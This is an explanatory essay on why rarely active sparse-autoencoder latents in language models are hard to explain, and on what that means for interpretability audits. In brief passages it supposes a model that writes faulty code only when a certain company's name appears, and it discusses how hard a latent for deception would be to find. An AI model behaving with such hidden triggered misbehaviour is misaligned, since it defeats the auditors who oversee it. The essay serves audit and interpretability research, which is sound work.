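# Why rarely active features in AI models resist explanation, and what that means for audits

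## What features, dictionaries and probes are, and what "rarely active" means

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. Researchers commonly break a language model's internal activity into a very large set of units, hoping that each will represent one recognisable thing, such as a city or a type of programming error. Most of these units switch on very rarely. Many of these rare units have no good explanation, and many rare concepts that a model can clearly talk about have no unit. These gaps limit how much of a model anyone can claim to understand. They may matter even more to auditors, who look for misbehaviour that a model might show only in unusual situations.

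### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, from which the next layer computes a new list. The vector reflects the preceding text as well as the token itself, so "bank" gets different numbers after text about rivers than after text about loans. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) studies Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

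A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents somewhere in these numbers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Most of the research assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, and that the vector reaches further along that direction the more strongly the feature is present. On this assumption Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the activation vector x as a sum:

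x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is that feature's strength on the current token (usually zero), and b is a constant offset.

If all the feature directions had to be at right angles to one another, 4,096 numbers could hold at most 4,096 features, which seems far too few for everything a language model knows. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports experiments in which small networks, trained on artificial data, stored more features than they had dimensions by letting the directions overlap. They did this when the features were sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. This kind of storage is called superposition.

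In the smallest case, a model stores two features in one number. A positive value stands for feature A and a negative value for feature B. A readout that turns negative values into zero recovers A exactly, as long as B is absent. When both are present, they partly cancel and the readout for A is wrong. Such errors are called interference. If each feature is present on one token in a thousand, independently of the other, both are present on only one token in a million, so their rarity lets them share the number with little interference. Shi and colleagues report that, in this two-feature case, a readout with the cut-off at zero approaches perfect recovery of both features as they become rarer, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

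Superposition also makes individual neurons poor units of explanation. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. Their presence does not prove superposition, because they also appear when a model's feature directions are at right angles to each other but do not line up with its neurons. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in models they had trained to have no superposition.

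### Dictionaries, probes and audits

A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, is a small separate network that tries to undo the packing. It takes an activation vector, expresses it as a combination of a few units out of a very large stock, and rebuilds the vector from those few. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet has this form:

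Encoder: f = ReLU(Ex + a)

Decoder: x̂ = Df + b

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, averaged over tokens

The encoder determines which units are on. Each row of the matrix E holds the pattern for one unit, and multiplying that row by x gives a score for how well x matches the pattern. The offset a raises or lowers the score, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so a unit stays off unless its adjusted score is positive. The decoder then multiplies each unit's strength fᵢ by its direction dᵢ, a column of the matrix D, and adds the results and a constant b to get x̂, the rebuilt vector.

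Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the loss small. The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the true vector and the rebuilt one, and it keeps the reconstruction accurate. The other term penalizes activity, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the direction. Without it, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the output unchanged.

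Other designs control sparsity more directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k largest activation strengths on each token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give each unit its own learned threshold and penalize the number of active units.

Many papers call the learned units "features", the same word they use for whatever the model itself represents. Lieberum and colleagues call the units "latents" to keep the two apart. The distinction matters here because a latent may not match any feature, and the model may represent features that no latent captures. Some latents do closely match something in the model. Templeton and colleagues found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages. When they forced it to ten times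 its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one property, for instance whether a tweet is happy. Someone has to choose the property beforehand and collect examples with and without it.

An explainer is a language model that reads excerpts that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. He et al. used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the explainer. They gave it the 20 excerpts that activated each latent most strongly, and also had it grade the clarity of the pattern from 1 to 5.

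In a white-box audit, the auditor can inspect a system's weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small internal change would alter the output). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a black-box audit, in which the auditor can only submit queries and observe the outputs.

Probes and dictionaries suit different jobs within such an audit. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that dictionaries are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance, and that simpler methods often do better once the concept is known. An auditor who suspects a particular fault can train a probe for it, but one who doesn't know what fault to look for needs something like a dictionary and reliable descriptions of its latents.

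### Why most latents must be rare

A latent's activation frequency is the share of tokens in a body of text on which its strength is above zero. Simple counting shows that the average frequency in a large dictionary has to be low.

Take a table with one row per token and one column per latent, and mark every cell where the latent is active. Counting the marks by rows and dividing by the number of tokens gives the average number of latents active per token. Counting them by columns and dividing by the same number gives the sum of all the activation frequencies. The marks are the same, so the two results are equal, and therefore:

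mean activation frequency = average number of active latents per token ÷ number of latents

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's second open collection of dictionaries. Some of these have 16,384 latents and a target of 100 active per token, so the average latent would be active on about 0.6% of tokens (100 ÷ 16,384), or one in 164.

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million latents. Of these, 65% were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live ones. Templeton and colleagues report that fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so the average live latent fires on less than 0.0025% of tokens (300 ÷ 12,000,000), or one in 40,000.

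A low mean firing frequency implies that most latents are rarely active, because frequencies can't be negative and so only a few can be far above the mean. At most a tenth of the latents can fire at least ten times as often as the average. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, this means that at least nine in ten living latents fire on fewer than one token in 4,000.

The typical latent is probably active even less often than the average, since a few very active ones account for much of the total. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies very active latents and defines a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. A latent at that threshold would be active as often as 4,000 average Claude 3 Sonnet latents combined.

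Latents tend to fire less often in wider dictionaries. Lieberum et al. counted firings over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens for dictionaries ranging from about 16,000 latents to about 524,000. Firing frequencies mostly fell as the dictionaries grew, although a cluster of very frequent latents remained. He et al. saw the same shift when they went from 32,000 latents to 128,000. They expected it because they kept the number of active latents at 50, which cuts the mean frequency from about 0.15% to 0.04% regardless of what the model contains. A latent's rarity therefore depends partly on the chosen dictionary width and is not by itself a sign of a defect.

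Whether a latent counts as rare or dead also depends on the sample size. He and colleagues counted a latent as inactive if it did not fire once in 100,000 tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would usually count as inactive by that test, but would almost certainly count as alive on the ten million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used.

### Different things called "rare"

A concept can be rare in text. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues trained their small model, and most concepts are much rarer. Concept frequencies in natural data tend to follow a power law, with a few very common concepts and many that hardly ever appear. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test bed that generates artificial features with known properties, uses power-law frequencies by default for this reason.

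How often a latent fires depends partly on how the dictionary divides up concepts, so a rarely active latent need not represent a rare concept. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has one latent for San Francisco, while the largest has eleven narrower ones, each of which can fire rarely even though the city appears in the text just as often. A specific concept may also have no latent of its own and instead be represented by a combination of broader ones. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City.

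Some mechanisms also run only in rare contexts. This kind of rarity depends on the model's own computation and on the situations in which people observe it. Suppose a model writes faulty code only when a certain company's name appears in the request. The name might activate a very rare latent, while the faulty code itself might depend on common, well-described latents that are active whenever the model deals with programming errors. Whether real misbehaviour works like this is an empirical question, and we can't infer the answer from the rarity of the trigger.

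Weak activation differs from all of these because it concerns how strongly a latent fires on a given token, not how many tokens it fires on. A latent can fire on only one token in a million and still fire strongly each time. Weak firings tend to have lower specificity, which is the share of a latent's firings on which the concept in its description is present. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script whose specificity was 81% overall, but 25% where it was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active. Sensitivity is how often a latent fires when the concept is present. In a random sample, the same latent missed five instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", and another Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places. A description can thus be right about a latent's strong firings but wrong about its weak ones, and can leave out the cases the latent misses.

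### Three accounts of the unexplained latents

Researchers have offered three main accounts of why a dictionary's rarely active latents are hard to explain. The first is that the model does have rare features, but the training text contains too few examples of each for a dictionary to learn them properly. The second is that many of these latents are by-products of the dictionary's training and match no feature of the model, so there is nothing to explain. The third is that explainers write wrong or overly broad descriptions of latents that do match features, and the scores meant to catch these errors miss them.

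More than one of these explanations may be true, even of the same dictionary, but they call for different remedies. Missing features call for larger dictionaries and more data, spurious latents for a filter, and poor descriptions for better explainers. The explanations also differ in what they imply for safety. An auditor needs to know whether misbehaviour that appears only in rare contexts depends on parts of a model that current methods cannot describe, and, if it might, how much evidence against such misbehaviour a search that finds nothing provides.

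## First view: models hold more rare features than dictionaries can learn

On the first view, the missing features are real, but dictionaries are too small and trained on too little text to learn them. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made this case in a short note in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each of these places has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary has live latents. The total would be more than a billion, most of them far rarer in text than the ones already found. The dictionary was also far from having a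 latent for Olah himself, though Claude could describe him.

Olah also raised the possibility that models have features for memorised text. A model that can recite a passage might have features that are active only at certain points in it, and there could be a very large number of these.

Olah called the unseen features a kind of "dark matter", and compared dictionary learning to a telescope that has so far shown only the brightest stars. Olah wrote that these features might be the vast majority, "although less important, since they're uncommon". That is true of any single feature, since one that is active on one token in a billion can hardly affect a model's average behaviour. But a billion such features would average about one active feature per token, so as a group they could matter a good deal. Average behaviour may also matter less to an auditor than a single harmful act.

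The argument also has a gap, because it infers what a model's activations contain from what the model knows. A model might answer a question about a café using facts stored in its weights, without having a separate direction for that café in the layer the dictionary was trained on. So it matters which concepts dictionaries learn in practice.

### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues tested whether dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for specific concepts. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt that named it and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described each latent, and a human rater judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. The model could list all of the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary this method found latents for only about 60% of the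 boroughs. Some of the other 40% may have had latents that were missed because Claude described them too vaguely, since the rater worked from the descriptions.

The same researchers then compared common and rare concepts, using 100 to 200 from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables). They chose single words with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. The counts contain some errors because, for example, a search for the metal "lead" also finds the verb. In all four categories, common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't, and the frequency above which concepts tended to have one was about the same.

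For each of the three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Concept frequency for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | slightly below one in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | slightly below one in 2.7 million tokens |
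| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | slightly below one in 12 million tokens |

A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens appears about 83 times per billion. For a concept that appears only once per billion tokens, the same rule implies that a dictionary would need roughly a billion live latents to have an even chance of including it.

It would also need more text. If learning each concept takes some fixed number of examples, the amount of text must grow in proportion to the number of live latents. The computation needed for training scales with the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens, so going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take about 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000, times as much. The true figure could be higher, because this estimate assumes that the share of dead latents stays at 65%, and that share had risen steeply with each increase in dictionary size.

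These results fit the first account well, but their cause is unclear. The dictionaries were trained on text that closely resembled Claude's own training text, so a concept that was rare in one was probably rare in the other. When a rare concept has no latent, the dictionary may have been trained on too few examples of it, or Claude may have been trained on so few that it never formed a clear feature. Templeton and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would be a failure of the dictionary.

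### Why common features come first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple model of how training divides latents among features. They assume that each latent serves only one feature, and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. Real features overlap, so this is a simplification. It lets them write the average loss as a sum with one term per feature:

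average loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of latents allocated to it, and N is the total number of latents. Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when the feature is present, including both reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Training then amounts to choosing the nᵢ that minimize the sum.

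Suppose first that every feature is discrete, meaning on or off. A feature with no latent adds 1 to the loss each time it appears. A single latent reconstructs it perfectly, leaving only the sparsity penalty λ, and a second latent gives no further improvement. The first latent for feature i therefore reduces the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), where pᵢ is the probability that the feature appears. This reduction is largest for the most common features, so the loss is lowest when the N latents represent the N most frequent features, one each. Every latent is then useful, and only a wider dictionary can reach rarer features.

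In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) derive a similar rule from different assumptions and test it. If dictionaries learn real features in order of frequency, a wider dictionary should keep the features of a narrower one and add rarer ones. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different bodies of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents.

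This is good evidence against the worry that wider dictionaries only split the same features more finely, as when one San Francisco latent split into eleven. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also found cases where a broad latent became harder to find at intermediate widths and returned at larger ones. But the persistent latents are mostly those for common features, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about the rare features Olah had in mind.

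Their theory also requires a suitable level of sparsity, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) illustrates why. It used small networks with 64 hidden neurons and a task with a limited number of meaningful features. With an adequate sparsity penalty, the number of features the dictionaries appeared to find levelled off as the dictionaries grew. With a very weak penalty, it kept rising because the dictionaries split single features into finer pieces. So getting more latents from a wider dictionary does not by itself show that the model had more features.

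### When common features use up the latents

Some features may be continuous. For instance, a model could represent the time of the week as a loop, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Researchers call such a feature a manifold, a curve or surface in activation space where each point represents a different value.

One or two latents cannot reconstruct a manifold perfectly, so extra latents may keep lowering the loss. Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on points from a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent fired on its own arc, and the arcs were shorter when there were more latents. The loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents. Because this pattern, called tiling, lowers the loss, training may put more latents on a common feature while rarer features have none.

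Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so a larger α means a steeper drop from common to rare. Suppose also that every feature is a manifold with loss L(n) = n^(−β). A small β means the loss falls slowly and keeps falling even at large n.

At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot lower the loss. The saving from one more latent, βpᵢnᵢ^(−(1+β)), must then be the same for every feature that has latents. Solving for nᵢ gives:

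nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

If β is smaller than α, then γ is above 1 and the sum of i^(−γ) over all features is finite. The most common feature then keeps a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes, and nᵢ = cN·i^(−γ) for some constant c. The rarest feature to get a latent is the one for which nᵢ is about 1. Setting nᵢ to 1 and solving for i gives the number of features found:

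features found ∝ N^(1/γ) = N^((1+β)/(1+α))

If β is larger than α, the number of features found instead grows in proportion to N, as in the discrete case.

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05 ÷ 1.5 = 0.7, so a dictionary with 100 times as many latents learns only about 25 times as many features (100^0.7). Learning 100 times as many features would take about 720 times as many latents.

Michaud and colleagues also ran a separate simulation in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete. With β far below α, a simulated dictionary of 100 million latents learned just 3 million features. Each discrete feature uses one latent, so about 97 million latents were on the single manifold. Adding another latent to the manifold reduced the loss very little each time the feature was active, but the feature was so common that the total reduction was still larger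 than from giving the next rare feature its first latent.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave like this, but they give a strong reason to doubt it. The points on their circle were all the same distance from the centre. In a real model, a feature also varies in strength, so its points lie at different distances. When the researchers added this variation, tiling stopped early, at about two latents per dimension, one for the positive direction and one for the negative.

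The Gemma Scope dictionaries show little sign of heavy tiling either. If many latents tiled one manifold, they would point in nearly the same direction, but few latents did. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a near-duplicate, but in the one dictionary examined closely, the near-duplicates were dead latents, which can't cover part of a manifold.

Their estimates of α are less helpful. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, firing frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, which they take to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model that exponent is 1+α, so if each latent matched one feature, α would be negative and tiling would not slow discovery. Latents may not match features one to one, though, and tiling would itself distort the firing frequencies.

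The Claude 3 Sonnet thresholds don't show whether α or β is smaller. In the allocation model, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as N^(−(1+α)) when α is smaller, and as N^(−(1+β)) when β is. Templeton and colleagues observed a fall close to 1/N, which suggests that the smaller exponent is near zero.

A dictionary with well-chosen sparsity might waste fewer latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports tests with 512 latents on artificial mixtures of known manifolds. When about four latents were active at a time, a compact group of latents covered each manifold. With fewer active, each manifold was spread over unrelated groups, and with more, many redundant latents fired at every point. Nobody knows in advance which sparsity setting is right for a real model.

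### Seeing a rare feature often enough

A dictionary can't learn a feature that never appears in its training data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) notes that if tokens were independent, a feature present with probability p would be absent from a sample of U tokens with probability (1 − p)^U. For a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens, a sample of 160 million would miss it about 85% of the time. The true chance of missing it is probably higher, since a rare name often appears several times in one document and nowhere else. Going through the same sample repeatedly doesn't help, but selecting text on a particular topic can, and some later methods do this.

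Koriagin and colleagues measured how many different tokens a dictionary needs before adding more different ones stops improving its reconstructions. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how much of it was repetition. At their largest training budget, a dictionary with 16,000 latents needed 20 to 40 million different tokens, and one with 128,000 needed 160 to 320 million. Both are roughly 1,200 to 2,400 tokens per latent, which fits the assumption that data must grow in proportion to dictionary size. At the lower rate, a billion latents would need over a trillion different tokens, though this extrapolates far beyond anything they tested.

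Even this estimate may be too low for rare features. Koriagin and colleagues judged dictionaries by the share of variance they explain. A feature present on one token in a billion adds almost nothing to the variance, so explained variance can plateau without the dictionary having learned that feature. Even if a latent does represent the feature, an explainer will have the same trouble finding examples of it.

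Dictionaries are also slow to learn the rare features that do appear during training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that under ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. For the same error, a feature active on one token in a million gets updates that are, on average, a thousand times smaller than those for a feature active on one token in a thousand. Adam, the optimizer used to train many dictionaries, corrects only part of this difference.

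Vafaii and colleagues built a dictionary method, BeFOND, that rescales the updates. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this makes the dictionary learn rare and common features at the same rate. BeFOND also takes several steps to work out which latents are active, so a latent can switch off once another has accounted for the same evidence. They trained a version with 524,000 latents on the small open model Gemma 2 2B. On 113 classification tasks that test how well a single latent can tell examples apart, it matched the Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same width after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with their 8 billion. On artificial data, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of the features better than the other dictionaries.

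Olah had left open whether dictionary learning could be made orders of magnitude more efficient, and thought the answer would decide whether the rarest features are out of reach. BeFOND is the best sign so far that large gains in efficiency are possible, though it needs more computation per token. The gains are in how fast a dictionary learns from the tokens in its training sample. Changing the updates can't help with features missing from the sample, and a sample of 6 million tokens has only a 0.6% chance of containing a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens.

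### Concepts without a latent of their own

The main reply to the dark matter argument is that a concept doesn't need its own latent. A dictionary could represent a particular café, like New York City in the example from Templeton and colleagues, by combining latents, in this case those for coffee shops, a neighbourhood and a style of décor. A thousand latents for places and a thousand for kinds of business can form a million pairs. On this view, 60% is only the share of London boroughs with a dedicated latent, and the dictionary may still carry information about many of the others.

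*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives some experimental support. In tests on artificial data with 5,000 true features, some dictionaries with fewer than 5,000 latents still represented pairs of features reliably, meaning that the latents active for a pair were those active for either feature alone. But each feature was present on 20% of the inputs, so the result may not carry over to rare features.

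Two similar cafés on the same street would share most of their broader properties, so distinguishing them would require more than a combination of those properties. Combinations are also hard to recognize for a person who reads the descriptions of latents one at a time, because neither "coffee shops" nor "the Mission District" would reveal that the two together stand for one particular café.

The reply also covers two situations. The model itself may represent the café by combining broader features, in which case no feature is missing. Or it may have a separate direction for the café, which the dictionary approximates with the nearest latents it has. The approximation should then leave some error, which is part of the difference between the true activation vector and the rebuilt one.

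### The other "dark matter"

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies that difference and also calls it dark matter. The term there means the reconstruction error, x − x̂, whatever its cause, while Olah used it for features too rare for a dictionary to learn.

They tried to predict the error from the original activation vector with a linear formula, using dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and about 247,000 tokens. If the error consisted of unlearned features, each with its own direction, a linear formula should recover much of it. The formula predicted about half of the error vector, though the share varied from 15% to 72% between dictionaries. The size of the error was far easier to predict, and wide dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as narrow ones.

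In the middle layers, the part of the error that the formula did not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew wider at the same sparsity, while the predictable part shrank. Engels and colleagues also trained a new dictionary on each part. The one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. They conclude that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could still learn.

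This result only partly supports the first view. The part of the error that shrinks as dictionaries get wider is what we would expect if wider dictionaries were picking up real features that narrower ones had missed. Those might include some of Olah's rare features, since very many rare features can together affect every token, but we can't tell from error measurements how many features there are or how rare each one is. The part of the error that stays constant suggests that dictionary size is not the only obstacle.

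In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point to the shape of the activations as another source of reconstruction error. They analysed 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The error fell as dictionaries got wider, but at different rates in different layers, and the geometry of a layer's activations predicted these differences better than the layer's depth did. In experiments with 150 artificial manifolds, the number of dimensions governed how quickly the error fell, and curvature governed how much remained at the largest width. A few straight directions can only approximate a curved surface, so part of the error may remain even in a dictionary with room for every rare feature.

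## Second view: many rarely active latents are not real features

A dictionary's training loss doesn't require each latent to match one feature of the model. A latent can lower the loss while representing a mixture of things, or it can be a leftover that does almost nothing. No explainer could find a single correct description of such a latent, and more training text might not help. There is good evidence that dictionaries contain many latents like this, but much of that evidence has little to do with rarity.

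### The ultra-low-frequency cluster

The clearest case comes from Bricken and colleagues, who plotted how often their latents fired in 2023 and found two humps in many of the plots. In one dictionary, the latents in one hump fired on about one token in 100,000, and those in the other on about one in ten million. Almost all of the more active group seemed to them to make sense, and almost none of the rarer group did. They called the rarer group the ultralow density cluster and judged it a by-product of dictionary training.

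Even the latents that made sense were very rare by most standards. In wide dictionaries with a strong sparsity penalty, the two groups overlapped in frequency, so the researchers could separate them only by also looking at each latent's offset and how well its encoder pattern aligned with its decoder direction.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and summarised the results in a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had the same encoder pattern, and on one input 95% of them fired at once. Removing them lowered Nanda's measure of reconstruction quality only from 92% to 91%. If thousands of latents share one pattern, they detect at most one thing, so asking an explainer for thousands of descriptions makes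 no sense.

The shared direction may still reflect some property of the model, because Nanda found it again after training another dictionary from a different random seed (the starting point for its weights). Nanda could not work out which property. Forcing a new dictionary to avoid that direction only produced a new cluster with a different shared direction.

One plausible explanation is that these latents were slowly dying. A latent that doesn't help reconstruction still incurs the sparsity penalty whenever it fires, so training makes it fire less. As it fires less, training also updates it less often, so it can keep firing at a very low frequency for a long time. This fits the finding by Bricken and colleagues that more of the cluster's latents died with longer training. It fits less well with Nanda's run, where the cluster's latents fired more often late in training.

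Later methods changed both the penalty and the treatment of silent latents. Dictionaries that keep only the k largest strengths have no penalty that pushes useless latents to stop firing. Many also add a training term to make dead latents fire. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts a latent as dead after more than 20 batches without firing, then trains the dead latents to rebuild whatever the active ones missed. For some of its dictionaries, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) follows a newer Anthropic recipe, which penalizes a dead latent according to how far its score falls short of its firing threshold.

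The cluster seems to have largely disappeared from some newer dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that in a dictionary of about 33,000 latents that used the k-largest rule, only a few latents fired extremely rarely over ten million tokens. But a revived latent may fire and still not match a feature.

### Splitting and absorption

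The latents in the 2023 cluster did almost nothing. Other rarely active latents contribute a good deal to the reconstruction but divide up the model's features in ways that are hard to describe.

The milder form of this is splitting, as when the single San Francisco latent became eleven in a wider dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw it with base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, and their dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three fired more on letters and another more on digits, but the third had no apparent pattern. It looked like an artefact until the researchers decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text, so failing to explain a latent is only weak evidence that it is not a real feature.

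Absorption is a more serious problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B represent the first letter of a word, a property that is easy to check. They trained a probe for each letter and looked for the latent that best matched it. One latent fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", even though the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. A latent specific to "short" fired instead.

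The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the feature "starts with S" has direction u and the feature "is the word *short*" has direction v, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector is u for other S words and u + v for "short". A dictionary with two latents can rebuild both vectors perfectly in two ways:

| | General latent | Specific latent | Sparsity penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
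| Separate | fires on all S words, adds u | fires on "short", adds v | 2λ |
| Absorbed | fires on S words except "short", adds u | fires on "short", adds u + v | √2 λ, or about 1.41λ |

The penalty is the one in the loss for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, each latent's strength times the length of its direction. The absorbed arrangement lowers the penalty by about 0.59λ each time "short" appears and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, so training favours it. The encoder can easily keep the general latent off for "short". If that latent's pattern is u − v, its score is 1 for other S words and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short".

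Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary learned one latent for each. When one feature appeared only with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing wherever the more specific feature was present.

The researchers also checked that the "short" latent carried the information about spelling in Gemma. Setting it to zero weakened the model's preference for the right letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. The effect was no longer significant when they first subtracted the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

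Neither latent now has an accurate short description. The general one fires on words that start with S, except "short" and any other words whose own latents have absorbed the S feature. Those exceptions depend on which specific latents this dictionary learned, so nobody could predict them from a list of examples where the general latent fires. The specific one fires only on forms of "short", but a description that mentions only this omits that the latent also represents starting with S.

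Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Widening the dictionary, the first view's remedy, may therefore make the problem worse, because each new rare latent may open another gap in a broader one. Such gaps would be especially worrying in a latent for deception, but the tests used first letters, an unusually simple property, and researchers lack equally reliable labels for deception.

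### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

If latents matched the model's own features, two dictionaries trained on the same activations from different seeds should learn mostly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one dictionary with a counterpart in another, once by encoder pattern and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). By this test, two dictionaries for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents. Two larger dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared only 30%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

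The rarest latents had no match in any other dictionary, while the most frequent had a match in all of them. Between these extremes, many unmatched latents fired more often than latents that every dictionary shared, so rarity was a poor guide to whether a latent would recur in other dictionaries.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this more finely with 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each for GPT-2. For each latent, they estimated the chance that a new training run would produce a close match. About 52% were stable (a chance of at least 95%) and about 10% were unstable (at most 5%). On average, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. The unstable latents tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

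The unstable latents also mattered less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. They were active less often, so the researchers switched off four of them for every stable latent, and this still did much less harm.

As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. If instability came only from a shortage of examples, we would expect this share to keep falling. But these latents are not rare in Olah's sense. A latent that fires on 0.18% of tokens is over 70 times as active as the average live latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, so the plateau is weak evidence about features that occur once in a million tokens.

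The unstable latents from different seeds pointed in different directions but spanned much the same subspace, a region of activation space with fewer dimensions than the whole, so they were not random noise. Two maps can cover the same field in this way while using different axes. As with the tiled manifolds under the first view, the group as a whole may represent something real even when no single latent does.

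An artificial example supports this view. Gerasimov and colleagues built data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane almost equally well.

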